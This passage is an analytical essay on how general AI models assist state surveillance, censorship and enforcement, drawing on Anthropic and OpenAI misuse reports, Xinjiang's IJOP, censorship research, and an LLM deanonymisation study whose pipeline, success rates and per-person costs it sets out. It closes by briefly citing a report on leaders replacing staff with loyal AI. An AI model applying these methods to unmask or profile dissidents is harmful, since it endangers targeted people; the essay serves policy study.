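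In Iran, a provincial security unit used Claude to write a browser extension that looked like a tool for prayer times but collected the identities of social media users. Another Iranian unit used Claude to analyse the connections in 155,216 tweets and produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

Much of the other work was reading and sorting. Anthropic links one platform to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. Its users gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural). In China, a contractor probably working for government clients set up an automated process in which Claude scored 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day for political sensitivity and rewrote each one as a briefing for officials. Press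 offices do similar work every morning, but this work also included listing dissidents as threats to stability. Anthropic says the operation showed no new capabilities and stood out because of its place in a bureaucracy.

Other users in China had Claude compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each dossier had to cover the person's China-related activities, any scandals, and anything officials could use as leverage. A police academy student used Claude to write guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as close monitoring or a coercive summons.

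The most demanding operation targeted Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army. The user worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect to possible informants, translated their replies as they came in, and checked whether the military terms and the psychology were convincing. It also used chatter from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to profile people who might be easy to recruit because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned.

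People outside government also use general-purpose models for surveillance. People whom Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used Claude to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

| Skill | Use in surveillance | Use in a harmless office |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Phone interception in Mali, browser extension in Iran | Billing and payroll systems |
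| Translation | Messages to possible informants in Syria | Letters to foreign customers |
| Summarising | Daily briefings on foreign news | Press reviews |
| Compiling facts about people | Dossiers on clergy and activists | Notes on a speaker before a conference |
| Classifying people and posts | Political leanings of social media users, measures against citizens | Market research, sorting of benefit claims |
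| Finding personal weaknesses | Choice of people to recruit in Syria | None with the same aim |

Only the search for people's weaknesses has no harmless counterpart, though its purpose is more unusual than the skill it requires. A debt adviser also looks for signs of money trouble and family separation, and a model that couldn't notice them would do that job poorly. For office work of this kind, the view that social control relies on general skill looks right.

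Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, discuss what the cases mean for people whom governments pursue abroad. All three work with the Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates digital spying. According to a summary of their commentary, the anoni.net community's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they say that operations like those in the cases used to require people with language skills, trained intelligence analysts and software engineers, and they take the cases as evidence that AI can replace part of that labour.

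Narrow programs could also do some of this work. A translation program could handle the Arabic and a classifier could sort the posts, but someone would have to connect them, and neither could judge whether a message would win a soldier's trust. In Syria, one person got all of this from one model in a conversation. This advantage of generality matters most to a small office that can't hire specialists.

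There is less evidence about staff savings than about skills. Anthropic writes in its overview that a Chinese religious-affairs unit has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, and that it produces thousands of investigations a month. The detailed account of the case contains no monthly figure or earlier staff numbers, but it does describe one person running what was probably an intelligence desk.

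### Plans and paperwork

According to OpenAI's case study *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025), people with apparent links to Chinese government bodies typically wanted help designing or promoting monitoring tools, but did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring. One user asked for project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan social media for extremist speech and for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs classed as high-risk.

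In a request much like the search for a protest organiser, a user asked ChatGPT who had organised a petition in Mongolia. It returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' names. This could mean that the model lacked the skill, that it held back, or that nobody had published the names.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics of the government. According to those reports, 300 people in one province worked on such campaigns. The user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. The user also claimed that teams in the province had experimented with two general language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, a narrow program that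 detects objects in images.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes users who mostly wrote political comments and made cartoons. They also asked ChatGPT for polished work reports, code to automate logins, and lists of usernames formatted for worksheets. One asked for a concept for a system that would watch "key persons" on social media and send warnings about them. ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data.

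These skills are even more ordinary than the ones in Anthropic's cases. Timing may explain part of the difference, since much of the activity OpenAI describes took place in 2025, when models were worse at long tasks. Users may also have done the sensitive work elsewhere. If the teams in the February case ran Chinese models on their own computers, as the user claimed, OpenAI would have seen little except the paperwork.

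### Linking anonymous accounts to people

The companies' cases show which skills people used, but not how well the models performed. Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for the political leanings that Claude assigned to social media users, and Claude itself produced the confidence ratings attached to them. Researchers have measured performance on a closely related task, identifying the person behind an anonymous account.

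Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, first tested an AI agent that could search the web. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, and the agent then tried to identify the person from the summary. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

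The agent also tried to identify scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some details removed. Lermen and colleagues ran it on 33 interviews and judged that it named nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, though they had no answer key. Li, another researcher, had earlier identified six out of 24. Lermen and colleagues correctly report 50% more matches than Li, but the success rates are almost the same (27% and 25%).

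When an agent uses a search engine, it is hard to tell what the language model contributes, so the researchers also built a system whose parts they could test separately. First, a language model turns a person's posts into a short profile, which can include profession, interests and writing style. The system then converts each profile into an embedding and looks for the closest other embeddings, much as a face recogniser does. Finally, language models read the best candidates, choose one or none, and rate their confidence in the match.

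The researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and asked it to find the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The results depend on how strict the system is set to be about reporting a match. At 90% precision, one in ten reported matches is wrong, and at 99% precision, one in a hundred is wrong.

| Method | People found at 90% precision | People found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
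| Matching on a fixed list of attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then a language model with low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Embedding search, then a language model with high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Embedding search is a fairly narrow tool because it only measures how similar two texts are. At 99% precision, adding general models that could read and weigh the evidence increased the number of people found about tenfold. For faces, however, specialised recognisers beat every general model. A face is a physical pattern that a program can learn to match. Two accounts may have little in common on the surface, and linking them may depend on understanding that a complaint about night shifts and a question about hospital software could come from the same nurse. The separate-skills view holds for faces but, on this evidence, not for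 text, even though identification had seemed to be its strongest case.

However, the narrow method used for comparison was weak. It matched on a fixed list of attributes and was adapted from an older method for linking anonymous film ratings to public profiles, which was not designed for free text. A program trained specifically to recognise authors might do much better.

It is less clear whether a more capable model would find more people. In these experiments, Lermen and colleagues varied how much a model reasoned before answering, not how capable it was. More reasoning helped at 99% precision but made no real difference at 90%. In a harder test, the system had to match users across film forums on Reddit using only their film reviews. More reasoning helped at both levels in that test, and at 90% precision it raised the share of people found from 5.2% to 8.5%.

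Anthropic has built a test of whether models can work out where people are from fragments of information, and it reports that models are making consistent progress on simulated intelligence tasks of this kind. This weakly supports the view that surveillance skill is part of general ability, since unconnected skills can also improve at the same time.

The amount of data made a bigger difference than the amount of reasoning. In the film test, at 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of the people who had discussed just one film on both sides of the split and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more, a fifteenfold difference. More reasoning raised the overall share by a factor of about 1.6. This result supports the resources view, and it means that someone who rarely posts has some protection even from a very good model.

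Larger searches are only moderately harder. When the researchers increased the number of Hacker News accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, the share of people the system found at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2%. They estimate that it would find about 45% among a million accounts.

All these figures probably overstate how many people a real search would find. Those who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and two halves of one person's posting history resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate do. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real searches.

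Even if it does, most of the matches could be wrong when few of the people have an account to find. Everyone in the LinkedIn test had one. At 99% precision, the system found about 445 of the 987 people and made about 4.5 mistakes, or one for every 220 people it looked for. Suppose an office looks for 10,000 people, only 100 of whom have an account in the collection, and the system makes mistakes at the same rate. It will find about 45 correct accounts and 46 wrong ones, so its precision will be

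45 / (45 + 46) ≈ 49%.

An office that acts on the list without checking it will be watching more strangers than suspects.

Lermen and colleagues think language models make it cheaper to identify the people behind anonymous accounts, but don't necessarily outperform a skilled investigator, who would notice the same clues. Most anonymous accounts were safe because nobody would spend hours on them, and that protection disappears when an attempt costs a few dollars. Pundyk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the operations in Anthropic's report, though neither set of evidence shows how many people governments have identified this way.

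### What the companies cannot see

Each company sees only its own users, and those users often move between products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. The cases therefore show that people use general models for surveillance, but not how much of the world's surveillance depends on them.

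The users' identities are also often uncertain. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) attributes the work to state-run surveillance operations, but Anthropic is more cautious about several of them. It has only low confidence that the person recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security, and medium confidence that a contractor produced the daily news briefings. This uncertainty matters less for studying the model's skills than for holding governments responsible, because the requests show what the model did regardless of who typed them.

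It is harder to work out what would have happened without the model. Anthropic calls the additional harm that AI makes possible "uplift", but none of the surveillance cases includes a comparison with a similar office that had no general model. In at least one case, older tools may have been good enough. In February 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on a leaked S2T brochure that advertised capabilities much like those Anthropic later found on the platform it links to the company. If the brochure was accurate, S2T could do much of this before today's general models existed.

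General models also make narrow tools easier to build and connect. The Malian platform recognises voices, and an Iranian user had Claude design parts of a system that combines number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. A program can recognise voices or number plates without general ability, but turning such programs into a working surveillance system requires a good deal of programming. Drexler expected AI services to build other services on demand, and here a general model did part of that job. So even if a developer left voice and face recognition out of a general model, the model could still write the code that builds them into a surveillance system.

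## Censorship and the prevention of collective action

A government that fears a protest can look for its organiser or delete the posts that would spread word of it. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, studied what Chinese censors delete. They downloaded posts before the censors reached them and checked later which had disappeared. In the first half of 2011 they collected almost 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, on 85 subjects ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

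The subject of a post made surprisingly little difference to whether censors deleted it. They deleted 24% of posts on the subjects that the researchers had expected to be most sensitive, and 16% or 17% on the others. Whether the posts concerned people acting together mattered much more. King and colleagues found 87 bursts of posts, identified the event behind each one, and compared the share of posts deleted during the burst with the usual share for that subject. For events that could lead to collective action, such as a protest or the arrest of a known organiser, the share was on average 27 percentage points higher than usual. It was 1 point lower than usual for government policies and 4 points lower for other news.

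According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet blocks, the censors deleted about 80% of posts during collective action events, whether the posts supported or criticised the government, compared with about 10% on other topics. They also censored a false rumour that iodised salt protects people from radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds to buy salt.

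*Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, contrasts this explanation with a 2014 argument that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations overlap because protests often threaten legitimacy, but the salt rumour fits only the first. King and colleagues could not see posts that software had blocked before publication, or anything people were too frightened to write. The censors' priorities may also have changed since 2011. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a set of questions that Chinese researchers released in 2024 for testing chatbots. The questions classed as violations of socialist values include one about planning a peaceful demonstration, but also one about how to criticise policy without breaking the law.

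### The part that takes understanding

Much of a censor's work needs little understanding. A simple statistical test can spot a burst of posts. Deciding whether the event behind it could bring people together takes political judgement, but with 87 bursts in six months, a small office could make all of those decisions. Most of the labour is finding all the posts about the event. King and colleagues think that censors judge only whether each post is about the event, because human readers would seldom agree on whether it would mobilise anyone.

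A keyword filter catches harmless posts and misses critical ones. After migrant workers rioted in the town of Zengcheng, a search for the town's name would also have returned posts about its lychee harvest. A filter also misses people who avoid the banned word. Chinese users write the characters for "river crab" because they sound like the official slogan about a "harmonious society", and "eye field" because it looks like the word for freedom. Blocking "river crab" will also delete posts about seafood. Irony gives a filter even fewer words to match. If someone thanks the police for treating a march so gently, a reader has to know what the police did to see that the post is an accusation.

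In 2013 no software came close to the accuracy of the censorship King and colleagues observed, so people did most of the reading, and a single website might employ up to 1,000 censors. Language models have much of the knowledge that earlier filters lacked. They learn puns, slang and political history in pre-training, and a user can include recent news in the instructions. A model needs the same abilities to summarise a group chat or answer a sarcastic customer, so this part of preventing coordination seems to depend on general skill. Narrow programs can still count posts, block known phrases and remove copies of a known photograph.

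### How Chinese systems censor now

Ryan and colleagues find that AI now does much of China's online censorship. Large technology companies sell moderation tools to smaller ones, which are legally required to police their users. Baidu's system sorts material into queues and leaves borderline cases, such as satire and coded speech, for people to review.

In more than 100 job advertisements from 2025, companies were still seeking human reviewers with "political acumen" and a strong sense of what is newsworthy. Ryan and colleagues take this as a sign of what the software can't yet do. That is reasonable, but most of the jobs pay only ¥3,000 to ¥6,000 a month (about $420 to $840). At those wages, a company answerable for every mistake might keep its reviewers even if a model could do nearly as well. The reviewers also report the software's errors to engineers, which helps automate the reviewers'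 work.

Ryan and colleagues also tested how models censor their own answers. They showed 200 images to four Chinese and two American models. The images included 160 on twelve sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and 40 controls. They asked each model, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to describe the image and explain its likely meaning.

The results depended on who was running the model. The Qwen model answered fewer than 30% of prompts with sensitive images through the international cloud service of its maker, Alibaba. When an American company ran it, Qwen answered 98% of them in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. Much of the censorship must therefore come from filters around the model, which another operator can leave out. The remaining refusals probably come from the model's own training. Alibaba seems to have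 censored Qwen without much difficulty, which counts against the hope, mentioned by Truex in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, that chatbots will undermine dictatorships because they are hard to censor. The censorship was imprecise, however. Alibaba's service also refused some photographs of protests unrelated to China, including Black Lives Matter marches, and answered only 85% of prompts in that control group.

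Withholding an answer is a different task from deleting other people's posts, but both require recognising sensitive material. The test offers a hint that this recognition depends on general ability. DeepSeek VL2, a smaller model with weaker reasoning, answered nearly everything and showed fewer signs of deliberate censorship, but Ryan and colleagues could not tell whether it was leaving things out or had failed to understand what the images stood for. Qwen and Baidu's Ernie had evidently recognised the subject they were avoiding, since they were the least likely to mention the Tiananmen crackdown and the most likely to write about the need for caution in their answers or visible reasoning.

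### The authoritarian data problem

The political scientist Eddie Yang's objection that repression leaves less useful data to train on applies to automated censorship, though largely not to face recognition. Frightened people mostly write guarded posts that contain little open dissent, so a program trained on those posts mostly learns to recognise guarded dissent. In a crisis, people start to write what they had been hiding, in language the program has hardly seen. According to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), performance drops more when "people reveal their true preferences".

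Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of dissenting posts are open in ordinary times and 60% are open in a crisis, and that the rest are guarded.

| What the program learned from | Guarded posts caught | Open posts caught | All dissent caught in ordinary times | All dissent caught in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored posts | 90% | 30% | 87% | 54% |
| Many more censored posts | 92% | 30% | 89% | 55% |
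| Censored posts and posts from abroad | 90% | 70% | 89% | 78% |

The program in the top row catches less in a crisis because the mix of posts changes, though it gets no worse at detecting either kind. Adding more censored posts barely helps, because nearly all of them are of the kind it can already detect.

Yang found the same pattern in an experiment described by Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. To approximate a working censor's software, he scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. The model became less accurate as censorship and repression increased. Adding more data from the censored platform made almost no difference, but adding Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects improved accuracy significantly.

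The free speech of other countries therefore helps the censor. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which Yang co-wrote, adds that data also flow the other way, so censorship and propaganda can influence AI built in democracies. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) doubts that foreign data can fully make up for the loss, because political talk inside China differs from what people write on Western platforms. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, advises Chinese users abroad to write plainly so that they don't give the censors examples of coded language.

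Poor data may also matter less to a ruler than Yang's argument suggests. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator’s dilemma?* that when a regime is repressive enough, its popularity becomes unclear to the opposition as well as to the ruler. Someone who can't tell that her neighbours are angry is less likely to risk joining a march. A commenter on Farrell's essay objected on more practical grounds that the Communist Party has held power since 1949 with the help of local officials and informants and can probably continue to.

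### The calibration dilemma

Even a censor with good data has to choose how suspicious a post or person must look before anyone acts. As with face matching, a lower threshold catches more threats but raises more false alarms. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The rarity of real opponents makes this choice painful. In one of Anastasopoulos and Lian's examples, one citizen in ten thousand is a threat and the model is 99% accurate. Apply those proportions to a region of 10 million people with 1,000 organisers, where the program detects 99% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

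- organisers flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- other people flagged: 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990

Fewer than 1% of the people on the list are organisers. If the police could cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% without missing more organisers, the list would contain about 1,000 innocent people, and about half the people on it would be organisers. But with the same program, they could reach that rate only by raising the cut-off, and they might then catch, say, 600 organisers instead of 990.

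Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons why better AI won't end the dilemma. People change their behavior once they learn what the program detects, and officials distort its data by hiding unrest or exaggerating threats, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the result "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls until they provoke a backlash and then suddenly loosens them. Their main example is China's abrupt retreat from its "zero covid" rules in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities.

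But this applies to censorship much less than to predictive policing, because dissent isn't rare in the places where censors look. Suppose 10,000 posts mention Zengcheng during the riots and half of them are about the riots. A program with the same error rates as before would correctly flag 4,950 posts and wrongly flag 50, so 99% of its deletions would be right. Mistakes also do less harm. Losing an unrelated post may annoy someone, but a mistaken visit from the police is much more serious. The censors in King and colleagues' study already accepted many false alarms, since they deleted supportive posts along with critical ones.

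Chinese regulators have specified how much error they will accept from chatbots. According to Ryan and colleagues, a 2025 national standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden topics and fewer than 5% of those on permitted ones. If one in a thousand of users' questions were forbidden, a chatbot that barely met both limits would refuse 950 forbidden questions and nearly 50,000 harmless ones in every million. The government can probably tolerate the mistaken refusals, since users lose only an answer.

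Some collective action can also be stopped without any prediction. In 2022, after a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly kept depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their covid health codes red. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite this as an abuse that damaged trust in the system. The officials needed a list of depositors and the power to change their codes, but no skill at reading anyone's intentions, as the resources view would predict.

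### What more general models change

Yang's experiment used a program built for one job, and a general model could weaken his argument considerably. A censor can describe to a general model what to look for in one paragraph, without collecting thousands of labelled examples. If the model was trained on text from many countries, that text already included a good deal of open dissent. Yang had to add this kind of data, so his result with Twitter posts is a reason to expect general models to stay more accurate in a crisis. If the program in the invented example caught 90% of both open and guarded posts, its accuracy would not fall.

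In a separate essay, Yang writes that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data can't solve the problem. That may well be true of a model trained only on censored text. China's 2025 standard pushes developers towards such training by telling them to exclude any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or undesirable. A developer who obeyed strictly might produce a chatbot that is safe for the public but unable to recognise what a censor needs to find. But censors can instead adapt an open model from another country.

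Training on censored or scripted text changes what a general model writes. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (Amed and Knockel, 2025) warns that models trained on censored text are more likely to produce answers that match the state's position. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen almost no Chinese state media. After further training on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, it gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic. Neither result shows that a model loses its ability to recognise dissent. The cautious reasoning in Qwen's answers suggests that a model can recognise a subject well and still avoid it.

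New symbols are harder to censor. During the protests of 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave a filter nothing to match. Law concludes that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". This is too strong for a model that can reason about context. A current model could probably work out what the paper meant from the week's news and a few hundred photographs of crowds holding blank sheets. But it would need those photographs first, so the earliest posts might get through. King and colleagues found that human censors made most of their deletions within a day, and a protest can grow a lot in that time.

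Evasion has a limit, because a call to join a march has to make sense to thousands of strangers, and a good general model can probably understand it too. A small group of friends can agree on a private code that no model could guess, but they can't use it to summon a crowd. General ability therefore threatens mass mobilisation more than quiet conspiracy. It also doesn't reveal the views of people who have stopped writing. Yang's argument still holds on that point, which matters more to a ruler who wants early warning of discontent than to a censor who only has to delete what appears.

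Minority languages are a partial test because text in them is severely scarce. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models are too weak in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean to monitor public opinion well, since companies have little reason to build good models for so few customers. The Chinese state is paying for them instead. A national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in all four languages and plans to use them in a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion. *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (Tibetan Review, December 2025) reported that China had launched a Tibetan language model in November 2025.

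A year later, the gap had not closed. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) examined how AI might help enforce a law that had taken effect about four months earlier and requires, among other things, that schools teach mainly in Mandarin. They found that AI policing of minority languages was weaker than most people assume. The models they tested would still write hate speech on request in languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian, and the state's progress with these languages was not reaching commercial models.

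Their test measures refusals, so it doesn't show that the models would miss hate speech in someone else's post. A model that can write an insult in Kazakh can presumably understand one. More likely, the developers' safety training, done mostly in more widely used languages, carried over to Kazakh less well than general language ability did. Even so, a model's general ability is uneven across languages, and a censor who needs Tibetan can't assume that a model that is excellent in Mandarin will also be good in Tibetan.

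The remedy may again come from abroad. About 13 million people speak Kazakh in Kazakhstan, and Mongolian, Uyghur and Tibetan also have speakers outside China. The Minzu laboratory collects online material from countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes and from minority regions within China. It describes this as a way to monitor opinion in both places, but the material could also supply some of the freer speech that Yang found useful.

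General models also ease the calibration dilemma, though they don't remove it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. Organisers are still rare, but more careful checking can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a general model reads everything the 100,980 flagged people have posted, keeps 99% of the organisers and clears 99% of the others. The list shrinks to about 980 organisers and 1,000 innocent people. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid for their identification agent, this would cost about $100,000 to $400,000. Human reviewers could do the same job, but Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly see them as a bottleneck, especially if the program produces a new list every week.

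The calculation assumes that the general model's mistakes are unrelated to the first program's, but they will often be related. A novelist researching a riot, a student joking about revolution or a police officer's report might mislead both. If a tenth of the innocent people on the list are cases like these and the model clears none of them, nearly 11,000 innocent people remain on the list and only about one in twelve of the remaining names is right.

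## Enforcement and the people who carry it out

After a program lists suspects, someone has to question them and decide whether to detain them. The authorities in Xinjiang, in north-west China, have done this on a very large scale since late 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites estimates that "political education" camps held up to a million of the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. One of the campaign's main systems is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data on everyone in the region and flags people for officials to investigate.

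### Crude rules and 200,000 officials

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that connects police and other officials to the IJOP, and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. Officers use the app to record people's details, report anything suspicious and receive "investigative missions", which are instructions to look into a particular person, vehicle or event.

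Officers can be sent on a mission because of ordinary behavior, such as using a phone registered to someone else, staying abroad too long, using an unusual amount of electricity or leaving one's registered home area without permission. A person can also come under suspicion because a relative has a new phone number. Officers must record whether people use any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

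Much of the system seems to run on rules of the form "if a, then b". The software detects deviations and leaves everything that takes understanding to officers. For example, drivers in Xinjiang have to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, while a camera reads the number plate. If the driver is not the car's registered owner, the IJOP sends an officer to find out why. A spreadsheet could make that comparison. When someone uses too much electricity, an officer receives the meter reading, visits the person and picks an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation or farming. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further.

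The risk scores were simple. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that administrators often rated people on a 100-point scale and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. If each deduction were 10 points (an invented figure), a bearded Uyghur man of 30 would start at 70 regardless of his behavior. A clerk could calculate these scores on paper, but getting the data was harder. Engineers told Kang that Xinjiang's databases were still unconnected when riots broke out in 2009, and that the government then set out to merge records from banks, railways and phone companies.

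Even so, the IJOP had gaps, and its records apparently did not always show whom the state had already detained. When an identity card stopped showing up in the system, the app sent an officer to ask why, and the possible answers included that its owner was in criminal detention or political education.

People made up for the software's weaknesses. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly and report on them. Human Rights Watch (2018) found that police and local officials had to log anything "unusual" they noticed during home visits. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that officials decided whom to detain, apparently without any prosecutor or court. Officials detained one woman after the IJOP flagged four calls from her sister's foreign number. The list gives terrorism or extremism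 as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but records no accusation that anyone in that group had committed or plotted violence.

This accuracy is terrible by any normal standard, yet the control was severe. False alarms matter much less to a government that is willing to detain almost anybody than to one that wants to catch only its real opponents. Officers can fill an arrest quota without a good classifier. An official told Human Rights Watch that every area had such a quota, so officers began picking up drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they considered lazy.

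The IJOP is therefore strong evidence for the resources view. Its data, its staff and the lack of any legal limit on them mattered far more than the skill of the software. However, the app shows only how officials deal with the system, and Human Rights Watch could not examine the central computers, which may have done more advanced analysis. Some checkpoints also used face recognition.

### When officers stop looking

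The official who described the quotas said that officers later rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the IJOP had lost track of a villager, they went to his house and asked whether he had been working in the fields. As long as he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. The official could not say whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness.

The app's designers had tried to prevent such slackness by having it score officials on how well they complete their tasks and log their location when they submit a form. Neglecting the work could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal. Ryan and colleagues add that the police had orders to follow the IJOP unquestioningly, although early versions wrongly classified some people as high-risk.

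But a location log proves only that an officer went to the house. A supervisor would have to read thousands of forms and notice how alike the answers were to discover that the questions were a sham. A language model could do that cheaply. General ability may therefore help enforcement more when it is used to watch the officers than when it is used to watch the public.

### What AI decides in policing, courts and prisons

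Elsewhere in China, AI is now used at every stage of criminal justice. The table gives examples from Ryan and colleagues, who warn that the agencies and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate what the systems can do.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Policing in Shanghai and Hangzhou | Spots illegal parking, raises an alarm when a crowd gathers, matches faces to fugitives | Respond to alarms and make arrests |
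| Prosecution in Shanghai | Reviews evidence, recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek | Decide, and explain any disagreement with the model |
| Civil and commercial trials in Shenzhen | Points out doubtful matters, drafts the judgment | Decide the case and confirm the draft |
| Prisons | Tracks inmates, flags supposed signs of anger | Send a psychologist, plan rehabilitation |

China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI would only assist judges and would never make rulings, but this may overstate how freely people decide. If the model in Shanghai recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, or it recommends prosecution and the prosecutor wants to drop the case, the prosecutor has to explain why, fill in an approval form and send it to a senior court official. These rules make leniency more work. Dahl's measure of power, M, could show how much the model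 affects decisions. Suppose prosecutors would seek prison in 70% of borderline cases on their own, but in 90% when the model recommends it. The model's M over them is the difference, 0.2, even though a person signs every decision.

The defence can't do much about this, because Shanghai's prosecutors don't disclose the data or algorithms behind a recommendation. Chinese courts already convicted 99.7% of defendants in 2024, so AI can hardly raise that rate much. It could have more effect on who goes to jail before trial, who gets bail and how long sentences are.

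Little of this began with general models. Shanghai launched its case-handling software, the 206 System, in 2019. Two academics with inside access found that it weighed more than 50 variables, including the severity of the alleged crime and the suspect's occupation and credit history, to advise on arrest, bail and home surveillance. A fairly simple statistical model can do that. Language models came later, and they mostly reduce the time spent reading and writing, which would also help any large law firm. In Anhui province, an AI system reportedly cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing routine cases, such as theft and dangerous driving, by 50% to 70%.

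### Cheap enforcement of small rules

Fines for minor offences need even less human work. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), a July essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, compares the coming systems to speed cameras "on steroids". They would detect littering, jaywalking or shoplifting, identify the offender and impose a fine at once. One town in Shanghai's Pudong District has already ordered something similar. According to Ryan and colleagues, its 2023 procurement document specifies software to find illegally parked vehicles and unauthorised street vendors and "intelligently enforce the law" against them, though it is unclear how much of this happens without an officer.

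Automation matters here mainly because it lowers the cost of enforcement. Suppose catching and processing one litterer takes $30 of an officer's time, and the fine is $20. The city loses $10 on every case, so it will enforce the rule only occasionally. If software can do the same job for 50 cents, the city makes $19.50 each time and has a reason to fine everyone who litters. The same law then becomes much stricter in practice. The essay's concern is that this could hinder social change. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use became acceptable partly because people could experiment with them while they were still illegal. Under perfect enforcement, few people could have done so, and others would have had little chance to learn from them.

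The essay's claim that these systems could enforce any imaginable rule is too strong for narrow tools. Somebody has to build a detector for each offence, and that works best for simple rules, such as those on parking. A camera program still can't judge whether someone took "reasonable care", which is Shevlane and Dafoe's example. A general model can take a rule in plain words and apply it to a new scene, so general ability widens the range of rules a government can enforce cheaply. The model will also make mistakes, such as fining someone whose receipt blew away, and a person will probably have to hear the appeals.

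### Replacing the people who can refuse

Automating fines also removes the officer who might have let the offender off. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers the extreme case, in which a leader replaces personnel with loyal AI systems. Such a leader would no longer depend on the soldiers, officials and technicians who can now refuse an order, warn others or stay at home.

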